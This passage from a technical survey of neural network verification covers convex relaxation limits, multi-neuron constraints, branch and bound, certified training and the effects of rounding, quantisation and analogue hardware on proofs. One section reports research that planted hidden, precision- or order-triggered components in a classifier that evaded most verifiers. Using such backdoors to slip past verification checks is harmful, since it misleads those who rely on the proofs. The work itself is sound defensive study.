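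Their tool, TwoSafe, handled networks with up to 500 ReLUs in a layer, networks with six layers of 50 ReLUs, and inputs with up to 561 dimensions. According to the paper, the previous best method could handle only 15 ReLUs. The weaker definition may account for some of this progress. The four case studies include a network that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. These networks are still small compared with those that local robustness tools can handle.

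SABRE, the tool of Fukuda and colleagues, tightens such bounds by splitting on the sign of a difference instead of the sign of a neuron. In the running example, if Δ3 and Δ4 are both positive, then Δ5 + Δ6 is at most Δ3 + Δ4 = 2Δ1, which is at most 0.2. The other three combinations of signs also give at most 0.2, so the split recovers the exact answer. In larger networks some imprecision usually remains, because the sign of a difference doesn't determine how much of it passes through the ReLU, so SABRE is incomplete. On 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance and image classification, it solved more cases in less time than methods that split on individual neurons.

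## Why the bounds become loose and how precision is recovered

Zonotopes, linear bounds and star sets all handle affine layers exactly, so in a ReLU network their errors begin at unstable neurons. These errors grow with the size of the input region and can multiply from layer to layer. To recover precision, a verifier can relate several neurons to one another or split the problem into cases. A developer can also train the network so that its bounds are tight.

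### How the error grows

The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex enclosure of a single unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u]. Its corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all lie on the graph of ReLU, so any convex enclosure must contain the whole triangle. The overshoot is largest at x = 0, where ReLU is zero but the triangle extends up to −lu/(u − l).

A larger input region makes more neurons unstable and increases the error at each unstable one. If a neuron's input can vary by r on either side of some value c, the neuron is stable and has no error as long as r is at most |c|. For larger r, the overshoot at zero is (r² − c²)/(2r). With c = 1, this is 0.75 at r = 2 and 2.4 at r = 5.

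Depth can make things much worse. Take the formula for x7 in the running example and subtract 1, which gives a small block that computes

max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) − 1.

For inputs in [−1, 1], the block's output also lies in [−1, 1], but the triangles give an upper bound of 2 because they put x7 in [0, 3]. If the outputs of two such blocks, each with its own inputs, feed into a third block of the same kind, the true output still lies in [−1, 1], but the upper bound rises to 4.5.

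In general, if the bound at one level is M, the bound at the next is 2.5M − 0.5. When both inputs equal M, the first ReLU contributes 2M. The second ReLU has an input of 0, but its range is [−(M + 1), M + 1], so its triangle allows an output of (M + 1)/2. After ten levels the upper bound is above 6,000, while the true maximum is still 1. This network is artificial, but trained networks show the same effect on a smaller scale, because loose bounds in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which makes the triangles there larger.

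### The convex relaxation barrier

DeepZ, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN all enclose each ReLU in a shape that contains the triangle, so none of them can be more precise than a linear program that uses the triangle itself for every neuron, with the tightest intervals such programs can find. α-CROWN can't pass this limit either, however well it tunes its slopes. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove that a family of methods based on dual optimisation problems has the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier.

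They then measured how much the limit matters in practice. For every hidden neuron, they solved one linear program for the lower bound and one for the upper bound, working through the layers in order. Finally, they solved one for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 nodes.

One experiment measured robust error, the share of MNIST test images that the network mislabels either as they are or after some permitted change. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, since every success is a real error. A verifier gives an upper bound by counting every image it can't prove robust. The team also ran an exact solver with a limit of one hour, which gives a range if it runs out of time. The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. The fast method in the last column, by Wong and Kolter, uses linear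 bounds with slopes chosen in advance.

| Training | Largest change per pixel | Attack | Exact solver | Linear program with triangles | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10% | 10–13% | 26% | 35% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20% | 20–49% | 66% | 76% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16% | 16–34% | 62% | 71% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 13% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| For provable robustness | 0.3 | 57% | 60% | 60% | 67% |

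In the first row, the exact solver gives an upper bound of 13 percent on the share of images that can fail, while the linear program gives 26 percent. About half of the linear program's bound therefore comes from the triangle relaxation, not the network. Solving the linear programs to optimality took an enormous amount of computation and improved on the fast method's bound by 9 percentage points, but most of the gap remained. Only the network trained for provable robustness had a small gap.

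A second experiment used ten images from each dataset to find the largest pixel change that the linear program could prove safe. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change at which an attack succeeded was typically 1.5 to 5 times as large. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. The true threshold lies between the two values, so these ratios are upper limits on how loose the proofs were.

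### Limits that hold for every network

The barrier experiments covered particular networks, but some theorems about boxes hold whatever the weights are. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line with alternating labels, such as −2, 0 and 2, surrounded by the intervals [−3, −1], [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. A network should give the right label throughout every interval strictly inside one of these three. Some ReLU networks do so, but for every ReLU network, whatever its size or architecture, box analysis fails to prove it for at least one such interval.

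A second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. The points lie in a row with alternating labels, neighboring points are 2 apart, and the network must give the right label everywhere within a radius α of each point. If there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up), it is impossible to prove this with boxes for any such network. For α = 0.5, the limit is reached at nine points, even though the regions around neighboring points are separated by gaps of width 1.

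The proof relies on the fact that such a network's output has to rise and fall between the points, so its slope must keep changing sign. The slope can change only where a ReLU switches on or off, and a ReLU that has switched on stays on for all points further in that direction. The slopes of these active neurons largely cancel in the true output, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes, so the output interval becomes too wide for points near the ends of the line.

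Two existence theorems limit the scope of these results. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) prove that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any tolerance δ, there is a network that approximates the function and whose outputs can be bounded tightly by propagating boxes. For every box of inputs, the computed output interval differs from the tightest possible one by at most δ. So if the regions with different labels have any gap between them, some network labels them correctly, and propagating boxes is enough to prove it. The three-point theorem doesn't contradict this, because its intervals can come arbitrarily close to touching.

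Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation for the low provable accuracy of image classifiers. The theorems can explain only part of this, because the regions in image benchmarks are usually small compared with the distance between differently labelled images. But the existence theorems don't guarantee that a suitable network is small, or that training will find it.

Tighter shapes have limits too, at least if we require exact bounds. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that for some functions of several inputs, no ReLU network that computes the function has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation. The maximum of two numbers is one such function. The obvious network computes max(a, b) as b + max(0, a − b). If a and b lie in [0, 1], then a − b lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle bounds the ReLU's output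 by (a − b + 1)/2. This gives

max(a, b) ≤ (a + b + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5,

although the true maximum is 1. The theorem rules out every other ReLU network for this function as well.

### Constraints on several neurons at once

The triangle bounds each neuron separately, so it misses relations between neurons that share inputs. In the running example, the triangles allow x5 and x6 both to be 1.5 at the input (1, 0), although no input makes their sum larger than 2. A constraint on both neurons can rule this out:

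x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5(x3 + x4) + 1 = x1 + 1.

The left side is a convex function of the inputs and the right side is affine, so checking the four corners of the input square is enough. Both sides equal 2 at the two corners where x1 = 1 and 0 at the other two. Adding the upper lines of the two triangles gives the bound x1 + 2, which is looser by 1 everywhere.

The joint constraint excludes the point (1.5, 1.5) and gives the exact range [0, 2] for x7. It also tightens the bound on the first score. In the previous back-substitution, x11 was at most 1.5x5 + 0.5x6 + 2, which equals 0.5(x5 + x6) + x5 + 2. Applying the joint constraint to x5 + x6 and the usual upper line to the remaining x5 gives an upper bound of x1 + 0.5x2 + 3.5. Its maximum is 5, which is exact, while DeepPoly gives 5.5.

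The improvement comes entirely from x3 and x4 sharing the same inputs. Since x3 is x1 + x2 and x4 is x1 − x2, the pair (x3, x4) fills a diamond that excludes the corner (2, 2) of its box. Salman and colleagues prove that if a layer's inputs could take every combination of values in a box, the separate triangles would together form the tightest convex enclosure of the whole layer.

Singh and colleagues introduced joint constraints of this kind in 2019 with k-ReLU, the method used in their tool kPoly. It derives joint constraints on the inputs and outputs of groups of up to k unstable neurons. PRIMA, a 2022 method by Müller and colleagues, approximates the convex hulls of such groups to save computation. Even so, joint constraints for all the neurons in a network require a lot of computation.

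*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes multi-neuron constraints for only a few neurons. The method first runs DeepPoly. If the proof fails, it estimates which neurons contribute most to the looseness of the output and selects two or three from one layer. It then forms sums and differences of these neurons' outputs, each corrected by a linear function of their inputs. Two neurons have 4 sign patterns, three have 20 and four have 72, so the method stops at three. It searches for the smallest constant that bounds each expression. To tighten a constant, it bounds the expression for every combination of active and inactive phases and keeps the weakest bound. A linear program then combines the new constraints with the old ones.

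In the paper's example, the output of a small network must never be negative. DeepPoly bounds the output by [−0.15, 40.1], so the proof fails. Eight joint constraints on the last two ReLUs tighten the bounds to [0.1, 26.1]. The true range is [16.1, 26.1], so the lower bound is still very loose, but it is positive, which proves the property.

Shmuel and Katz built the method into the verifier Marabou and ran 344 robustness queries on fully connected MNIST networks, allowing almost four hours for each query. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly alone and 301 with the partial constraints. With joint constraints on nearly all unstable neurons, it solved only 94 because it spent too long computing the constraints. Of the 99 queries gained by the partial method, 65 came from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On one network with products and a softmax function, the more compute-intensive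 version solved all 36 queries, compared with 29 for the partial method and 10 for DeepPoly.

A verifier can also tighten the enclosure of a single ReLU without involving other neurons. The method in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates the ReLU's output to all the inputs of the affine layer before it, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. For the maximum of a and b, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − b everywhere in the square, so b plus this output is at most 1, which is the exact maximum. In the running example, x5 is at most 1 + x2 and x6 is at most 1 − x2, so their sum is at most 2, which is again the exact maximum of x7. The joint constraint is still tighter inside the square. For example, it limits the sum to 1 at the input (0, 0).

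No amount of joint constraints makes the bounds exact for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a network in which the first layer's outputs (u1, u2) can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes

|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

The true minimum is 1. A convex enclosure of the first layer's outputs must include the midpoint, where this expression is 0, so any method that encloses one layer at a time gets a lower bound of at most 0. Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, even with the tightest convex enclosure of each layer. Similar limits hold for constraints that span any fixed number of layers, and for the sigmoid and tanh.

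They also describe two ways to get exact bounds. One rewrites the network with additional ReLUs that leave its function unchanged but make the joint constraints exact. The other divides the input region into convex pieces and analyses each piece separately.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers use the second approach, in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If these bounds don't prove the property, it splits the problem into two cases and bounds each one. It drops the cases it has proven and keeps splitting the rest until none remain or it finds a counterexample.

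One way to split is to cut the range of an input. Boxes alone can't prove that the first score in the running example, x11, stays below 6, because their upper bound is 7. Cutting the input square at x2 = 0 gives tighter bounds. In the lower half, x5 is at most 1 and x6 at most 2, so x7 is at most 3, x8 at most 1 and x11 at most 5. In the upper half, the bound on x11 is exactly 6, which isn't enough. Cutting that half again at x2 = 0.5 gives bounds of 5 and 5.5, so x11 stays below 6 on all three pieces, which completes the proof.

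How much splitting helps depends on which input we cut. If we had cut at x1 = 0 instead, the bound in the right half would still be 7. The number of inputs matters even more, since cutting every pixel of an MNIST image once produces 2^784 pieces. Input splitting therefore works best for networks with few inputs, such as controllers and collision-avoidance systems.

For images, verifiers usually split a ReLU into its inactive phase, where the output is zero, and its active phase, where the output equals the input. Neither phase needs a triangle. Suppose we want to prove that x7 is at most 2, where the triangles give 3. If x3 ≤ 0, then x5 = 0 and x7 = x6, which is at most 2. If x3 ≥ 0, then x5 = x3, and the upper line for x6 gives

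x7 ≤ x3 + 0.5x4 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

This case needs another split. If x4 ≥ 0, then x7 = x3 + x4 = 2x1, which is at most 2. If x4 ≤ 0, then x7 = x3, which is also at most 2. Three cases are therefore enough. An exact star-set analysis splits ReLUs in the same way, but it splits every unstable neuron, while branch and bound stops once the bounds suffice.

### Using the split constraints: β-CROWN

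Replacing x5 by x3 in the case x3 ≥ 0 removes the triangle, but ordinary back-substitution does not use the condition x3 ≥ 0, so a bound can get worse. The margin between the two scores is x5 + x6 + 1. In this case, with 0 as the lower bound on x6, the margin is at least x1 + x2 + 1. Over the whole input square, the minimum of that expression is −1, at (−1, −1), a point that the condition x3 ≥ 0 excludes.

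β-CROWN, a 2021 method by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, carries the condition into the bound. If z is the input of a neuron in its active phase, the method subtracts βz from the expression during back-substitution, for some β ≥ 0. Since z is at least zero in this case, this can only lower the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. For the inactive phase, it adds βz instead. In the example, the expression becomes

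x1 + x2 + 1 − β(x1 + x2),

and its minimum over the square is 1 − 2|1 − β|. At β = 0 this is the old bound of −1. At β = 1 it is 1, the exact minimum.

Every split neuron has its own β. The minimum over a box still has the closed form from CROWN, so the verifier can tune the β's and the slopes α together by gradient ascent, hence the name α,β-CROWN. As with the slopes, every permitted value of β gives a sound bound.

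With enough splits, the method is complete for ReLU networks. Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed phase, the network is a single affine function on a set of inputs defined by linear constraints. By linear programming duality, the best β's then give the exact minimum of the margin on that set, so the verifier either proves the case or finds an input that violates the property. Some combinations of phases contain no inputs, and the verifier can discard them. This argument doesn't apply to smooth activation functions, because splitting a neuron's range allows tighter bounds but doesn't make the function linear on each piece.

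A network with k unstable ReLUs can require checking up to 2^k cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, the running time depends largely on how early the bounds settle each case. Tighter bounds need fewer splits but take longer to compute, so Shmuel and Katz use joint constraints only before the first split and DeepPoly after it.

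### Shrinking the cases: Clip-and-Verify

Splitting a neuron can also tighten the intervals of other hidden neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) updates these intervals without a new pass through the network for every case. The verifier has already bounded each hidden neuron by linear functions of the inputs, so if it can rule out part of the input region, it only has to evaluate these stored functions on the smaller region. In one example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a new pass.

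The verifier shrinks the region using linear constraints it has already computed. Some come from splits, because fixing a neuron's phase limits which inputs are possible. Others come from failed proofs, since if the linear bound on the output is tight enough to prove the property for some inputs, the verifier only needs to consider the rest.

Suppose we want to prove that the first score in the running example, x11, stays below 5.2. DeepPoly's upper bound, x1 + 0.5x2 + 4, can reach 5.5, but it proves the property wherever x1 + 0.5x2 is less than 1.2. For the remaining inputs, x1 must be at least 0.7, since x2 is at most 1, and x2 must be at least 0.4, since x1 is at most 1. The smallest box around these inputs is [0.7, 1] × [0.4, 1], which has less than a twentieth of the original area. In this box x3, x7 and x8 are always positive, so x11 equals 2x3 + 1, which is at most 5. This proves the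 property without any splits.

Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping, because the new box usually contains some inputs that the constraint excludes. A second method, complete clipping, optimises the stored bounds over the exact remaining region. With one constraint, the verifier only has to choose a single multiplier, like the β above, and can find the best value by sorting a list of candidates. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while a commercial linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds even when it stopped after ten iterations.

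The next table compares α,β-CROWN with and without complete clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits inputs. The times are totals for the properties that each version verified.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Time without clipping | Time with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
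| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Networks for computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

The number of cases fell by up to 96 percent, but the time fell by much less, and on the third benchmark it nearly doubled. Relaxed clipping removed fewer cases there but reduced the time to 1,166 seconds. The number of verified properties hardly changed, rising by one on the collision-avoidance benchmark.

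Clipping made a greater difference on two problems about the stability of a flying quadrotor. Without it, α,β-CROWN failed to finish either problem in three days. Complete clipping solved the first in 22 hours, going through more than a billion cases, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours. The second covers a larger range of states, and only complete clipping solved it, taking 29 hours.

On image classifiers, where the verifier splits ReLUs, clipping increased the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 on one CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on one based on Tiny ImageNet. Adding BICCOS, a method that learns joint constraints from cases it has already ruled out, raised these to 131 and 144. The paper's upper limits on how many could be verified are 168 and 157, so 37 CIFAR-100 and 13 Tiny ImageNet properties remained undecided. On a small vision transformer, clipping halved the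 average time, but the share of verified images rose only from 59 to 61 percent.

### Training the network for tight bounds

Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the network labels each training image correctly. Certified training adjusts them to increase a lower bound on the margin over the whole region around each image. The bound is computed with ordinary arithmetic, so the program can differentiate it with respect to the weights.

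In experiments by Salman and colleagues with pixel changes of up to 0.1, training with provable bounds instead of against attacks lowered the linear programs' upper bound on the robust error from 62 to 17 percent, while the test error on unchanged images rose from 3.3 to 4.1 percent. Training for larger changes reduced accuracy much more. The network trained with provable bounds mislabelled 16 percent of unchanged images when trained for changes of up to 0.2, and 39 percent at 0.3, compared with 2 percent for ordinary training. The network has only 200 hidden neurons, and a larger one might have lost less accuracy.

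The tightest bounds do not always work best in training. Salman and colleagues point to a 2018 result by Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with boxes and, after careful tuning, achieved the best verified accuracy of the time. Boxes are loose on ordinary networks, but this matters less here because training can move the weights toward values for which boxes are tight. The existence theorems show that such networks exist.

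Box bounds also give a smoother training objective. DeepPoly's area rule switches abruptly between slopes of 0 and 1, so a tiny change in the weights can change the bound sharply. This happens in the running example when a small bias t is added to both x3 and x4. At t = −0.01, DeepPoly uses slopes of 0 and gives a lower bound of 1 on the margin. At t = 0.01, it uses slopes of 1 and the bound drops to −0.98. The true minimum is 1 in both cases, and so is the box bound once the subtraction is folded into the last layer. Near such a jump, the gradient is of little use for training.

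Jumps in the slope can't be the whole explanation, because DeepZ's slope changes continuously. Tighter methods also depend on many terms cancelling across layers, which probably makes their bounds harder to improve by small steps. Tuning the slopes as in α-CROWN would remove the jumps, but it requires another optimisation inside every training step. Boxes need little computation, which leaves time for larger networks and longer training.

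The loss of accuracy remained large on harder images. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60 percent, while ordinary networks labelled more than 95 percent of unchanged images correctly.

Better verifiers can reduce the need for certified training. Zhou and colleagues (2025) also tested networks trained only against attacks, with nothing in the training to tighten the bounds. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, they verified 48.5 percent of images out of a possible 50. On an MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3, they verified 76 percent out of a possible 76.5. But on a larger CIFAR-10 network they verified only 51.5 percent out of a possible 65, so the gap can still be large for networks trained this way.

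## What the guarantee covers: rounding, quantisation and hardware variation

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the program that runs computes a slightly different function. It rounds the result of almost every operation, and it may store each weight in only a few bits or run on circuits that vary from chip to chip. An analyser can bound these deviations too, but each kind needs its own method.

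### Rounding depends on the order of operations

Floating-point arithmetic stores each number with a limited number of binary digits. In the 64-bit format, numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart, so the format has no exact value for 2^53 + 1, and the computer rounds it to 2^53. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this sum to explain why a deployed network differs from its theoretical model. Precision also matters, because (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 is 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit.

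Every neuron in an affine layer computes a sum, often a long one. The order in which a computer adds the terms depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that fast convolution algorithms cause further differences.

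These errors are usually tiny. In the running example, the first score is always ahead by at least 1, while the rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic add up to less than 0.00001, so they can't change the label. They matter when the margin is very small or when large numbers cancel, as in the sum above.

### Outward rounding

An analyser also computes in floating point, so rounding can make its own bounds wrong. If it evaluates (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 with ordinary rounding, it gets the interval [0, 0], which excludes the exact value of 1. Outward rounding fixes this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Then 2^53 + 1 becomes [2^53, 2^53 + 2], and subtracting 2^53 gives [0, 2], which contains 1.

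Singh and colleagues extend this to DeepPoly's linear bounds by replacing each coefficient with a small interval. If the interval contains zero, the coefficient's sign is unknown, so DeepPoly uses the neuron's numerical range instead of one of its linear bounds. Rounding can also make a line cross the sigmoid or tanh curve it should bound, which happens often when the input region is small. DeepPoly detects these cases and uses a box instead. The paper describes DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point arithmetic, and the earlier tools Reluplex and Fast-Lin as unsound.

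Lemesle and colleagues claim more narrowly that PyRAT's bounds contain the result of exact real arithmetic. This holds only on CPUs, because PyRAT can't control the direction of rounding on a GPU, and only in sound mode, which users can switch off to save time. Linear programming solvers can also produce wrong bounds, since many don't account for their own rounding errors. PyRAT instead tunes multipliers for the dual problem, much as β-CROWN does, so an inaccurate search loosens the bound but can't make it wrong.

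Ignoring rounding can lead to false proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a way to find inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers.

### Bounding the program instead of the formula

Even with outward rounding, the bounds may not contain what the deployed program computes. For example, a program that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 in double precision outputs 0, because 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53. If the analyser evaluates the sum as (2^53 − 2^53) + 1, no step needs rounding, so it gets the interval [1, 1]. This contains the exact value but not the program's output.

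Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact result, and practically sound if it bounds every result the deployed program can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic that adds terms in one order can miss the result of adding them in another, whatever the rounding mode. DeepPoly and CROWN have the same weakness because, for a sum of constants, they reduce to interval arithmetic. Zonotopes give slightly wider intervals, which can still miss results. The analysis would be safe if it computed the lower bound using the order that gives the smallest result and the upper bound using the order that gives the largest. But sorting the terms by size doesn't always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard.

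To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues added hidden components to an MNIST classifier. Each component responded to the precision or the order of the arithmetic operations and could make the network give wrong labels. The altered networks labelled 98 percent of test images correctly in some environments and almost none in others. The team then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. Every configuration missed the component that responded to precision. Every configuration also missed the hardest to detect of the three components that responded to order, but detected the easiest. Only DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them detected the remaining one, and the team attributes those detections to luck.

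These networks show what someone who supplies a network could hide from a verifier, but not how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. The hardest component never changed a label in the eight environments the team tried, although some order of addition would trigger it. PyRAT was not among the verifiers, and the results don't contradict its claim, which concerns only exact arithmetic.

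If the program always performs the same operations in the same order, an analyser can match that order and the precision exactly, which makes interval bounds practically sound. But *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries with reproducible results run more slowly and take more engineering work. Standard network file formats also omit many implementation details, so some researchers write the network as a C program and apply software verification tools.

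An analyser could also allow for every order of summation at once by widening each neuron's bounds to cover the rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, barring overflow and underflow, classical error analysis shows that the rounding error of a weighted sum with n terms is at most about n · 2^−24 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 1,000 terms, that factor is about 0.00006. The extra width would grow from layer to layer, however, and fast convolution algorithms would need a different formula because they don't compute the plain sum.

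### Quantised networks

Quantisation replaces a network's weights and activations with integers of a few bits, which saves memory and energy. With four fractional bits, the weight 0.3 is stored as the integer 5, which represents 5/16, or 0.3125. Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow, so quantisation removes the uncertainty that this order causes in floating-point arithmetic. But the quantised network computes a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to it.

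One way to transfer the proof is to bound the quantisation error, meaning the difference between the two networks' outputs on the same input. In the running example, the label stays the same if quantisation changes each score by less than 0.5, half the smallest lead.

Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, compute such bounds with zonotopes. Each hidden neuron of the quantised network rounds its input to the nearest integer and then limits it to the range from 0 to C, the largest integer the format can hold. The lower limit does the work of ReLU. Enclosing the rounding and the limits separately would add two noise symbols per neuron, so Debbas and colleagues use a single strip,

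y = λx + μ + eε_new, with ε_new in [−1, 1].

The best strip depends on the neuron's input range [l, u]:

| Input range | Enclosure of the output |
|---|---|
| Entirely at or below −½ | The constant 0 |
| Entirely at or above C + ½ | The constant C |
| Between these limits | A constant if all values round to the same integer, otherwise slope 1 with an error of ½ either way |
| Crosses only the lower limit | A strip with slope r/(r − l − ½), where r is u rounded |
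| Crosses only the upper limit | The mirror image of the previous case |
| Crosses both limits | The narrower of two candidate strips |

Suppose x3 in the running example, which ranges over [−2, 2], is rounded to whole numbers and C is larger than 2. The strip then has slope 2/3.5, or about 0.57, and height 1.43, compared with slope 0.5 and height 1 for DeepZ's strip for the unrounded ReLU. If x3 is rounded to multiples of 0.25 instead, the slope falls to 0.52 and the height to 1.10, so finer rounding brings the strip closer to DeepZ's. Debbas and colleagues prove that no strip can be narrower than theirs. A second version of their method adds linear constraints that exclude impossible outputs, such as negative ones.

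They tested both versions on ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, using 6, 8 and 10 bits and five sizes of region around one input. For comparison, they ran the fast symbolic stage of QEBVerif, an earlier tool that analyses the difference between the two networks. The table gives the average width of the error bounds, so narrower is better.

| Largest change per input | Zonotope | Zonotope with constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic stage |
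|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 19/256 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
| 26/256 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

Plain zonotopes took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the other two methods usually took between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds. The constraints helped most with 6 bits. At 6/256, they reduced the width to 5.1, compared with 34.3 for QEBVerif. With 10 bits, QEBVerif was slightly tighter. The team left out QEBVerif's slower refinement stage.

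For larger regions, the width of the zonotope bounds probably reflects the looseness of the analysis more than the quantisation error. At 19/256, changing the number of bits changed the width by less than 0.3 percent, although more bits should reduce the error. The likely cause is that the method analyses the two networks separately and subtracts the results, which loses most of the relation between them. Using the same noise symbols for both networks' inputs left the average width almost unchanged, perhaps because the activation layers still add unrelated symbols to each network.

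### Analogue circuits

An analogue chip represents neuron values as electric currents. Joining wires adds the currents, and transistors multiply them by the weights. This uses little power, but small manufacturing differences in the transistors make the weights vary from chip to chip.

Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) analyse a circuit with 64 possible weight values between −2 and 2. Its transistor model has more than 50 parameters, but in simulations two of them, φ1 and φ2, accounted for most of the variation. The team therefore models each weight as a polynomial of degree at most three in φ1 and φ2, plus a small term for the remaining variation.

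An affine layer then multiplies a set of possible inputs by a set of possible weight matrices. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues represent the weights with a matrix polynomial zonotope, a polynomial zonotope whose points are matrices. The weights share the factors for φ1 and φ2, so the analysis can track how they vary together.

A simplified version of the running example shows the benefit. Suppose one factor α scales every weight in the first two affine layers by 1 + 0.1α. At the input (1, 0), x5 and x6 both equal 1 + 0.1α, and the next layer gives

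x7 = (1 + 0.1α)(2 + 0.2α) = 2 + 0.4α + 0.02α² and x8 = 0.

An ordinary zonotope can't represent the α² term exactly. Using a separate interval for each weight would lose the cancellation in x8 and give [−0.4, 0.4].

On three small datasets, the analysis took between 1 and 10 seconds per input, after a one-time setup of 12 minutes. Running 1,000 circuit simulations took between 14 minutes and almost a day, though on a different computer. In one example on a dataset of iris flowers, the polynomial method verified the label, while ordinary zonotopes with a linear model of the variation did not verify it.

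The next table shows the share of test inputs that the team verified as correctly labelled when φ1 and φ2 may deviate by one, two or three standard deviations (σ).

| Network | No variation | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris flowers | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

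Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues conclude from the 2σ results that about 95 percent of the chips would be usable. This is too optimistic, at least for the convolutional network, which loses 29 percentage points. The 95 percent figure also holds only for a single normally distributed parameter. If φ1 and φ2 vary independently, both stay within 2σ on only about 91 percent of chips.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the circuit. The proof covers every weight matrix in the modelled set, but a real chip's weights can fall outside that set. Even with a range of 3σ, the enclosures contained only 98 to 99.5 percent of the simulated outputs on average. The model leaves out electrical noise and random differences between transistors on the same chip.

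### Inputs, properties and verifiers

Even if the analysis handles the arithmetic perfectly, a proof covers only the chosen input region. DeepZ and DeepPoly both prove that the first score in the running example stays below 6 when the inputs lie in [−1, 1], but at (1.5, 1.5), outside that region, the score is 7.

The property may also not express what its author wants. For example, local robustness as Lemesle and colleagues define it doesn't require the shared label to be correct. The running example assigns the first label to every input, so it is robust everywhere but would be useless as a classifier.

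Mistakes in writing a property can be harder to notice. If someone forgets to convert feet into the scaled units that a network expects, the verifier will analyse the wrong region. If the input conditions contradict one another, the region is empty and every property holds. A reference system can sometimes help. For the collision-avoidance networks, Lemesle and colleagues describe a property that requires each decision to match the lookup table that specifies the system, but no such table exists for recognising pedestrians in images.

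The verifier itself can have bugs. Zhou and colleagues exposed some in three tools using planted counterexamples. A reported counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To make a proof checkable too, the verifier can output a certificate for a smaller, independent program to check. For the running example, the certificate could consist of two facts, that x9 is never negative and that x11 − x12 equals x9 + 1. For a proof by linear bounds, it would list the slopes and multipliers, so the checker could recompute the bounds without searching for good values. A branch-and-bound proof needs such a list for every case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole region. If the verifier worked on a merged network, the certificate must also show that this network over-approximates the original.

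Developers can also prove the verifier's own code correct. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified robustness certifier. Neither approach removes the need to handle rounding in the deployed network. A checker that computes with exact fractions makes no rounding errors of its own, but it still confirms a statement about the network as computed in real-number arithmetic.

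## Merging neurons into a smaller network

A merging abstraction replaces the original network with a smaller, abstract one that an ordinary verifier then analyzes. This can save a lot of time, because each ReLU can double the number of cases a complete verifier has to check.

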